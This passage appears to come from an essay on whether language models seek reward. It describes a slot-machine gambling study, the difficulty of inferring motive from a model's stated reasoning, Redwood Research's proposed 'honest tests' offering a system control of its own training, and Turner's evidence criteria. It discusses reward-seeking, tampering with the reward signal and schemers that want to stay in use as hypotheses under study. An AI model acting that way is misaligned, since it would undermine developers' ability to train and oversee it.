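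On the surface, gambling experiments come closest to the addiction analogy. In 2025, Seungpil Lee and colleagues had language models play a simulated slot machine that would lose them money on average. The models went bankrupt more often when they could choose the size of their bets, and they sometimes bet more to recover their losses, as people with gambling problems do. But their winnings were not reward in the technical sense. They did not change the models' parameters, so they could not act on the models as a jackpot or a dose of cocaine acts on a brain. The models had been trained on a great deal of human writing about gambling and may have reproduced its patterns. The study is a useful warning about letting models manage money, but it provides almost no evidence about whether they seek reward.

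A model's reasoning can leave its motive unclear, though reading it would seem a more direct way to find out. Turner points out that even a plain statement such as "to get higher reward, I should do this" has several explanations. The model may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating what it has read about how AI systems think. It may also want reward as a means to something else, or for its own sake.

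Redwood Research proposes *honest tests*, in which developers truthfully offer a system full control of its own training inside a sealed environment and watch whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A system that cares only about its current reward should accept, even if it expects to lose that control afterwards. Acceptance would be strong evidence that something had gone wrong. A refusal would be harder to interpret, because the system might care about its task, be an influence-seeker or a schemer that wants to stay in use, or seek reward but suspect a trick. If developers train a system until it refuses, they may only teach it to disbelieve the offer.

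Turner has said he would change his mind if a published result showed a system that, after ordinary training, chose reward over completing the task more than 70 per cent of the time across varied situations. The system would also have to try to influence the reward signal, and its training could not have included instructions to maximise reward or examples of doing so. To rule out imitation, he would want either the result to hold for a model that had never read about misbehaving AI systems or other good evidence that reinforcement learning alone had produced the behaviour.
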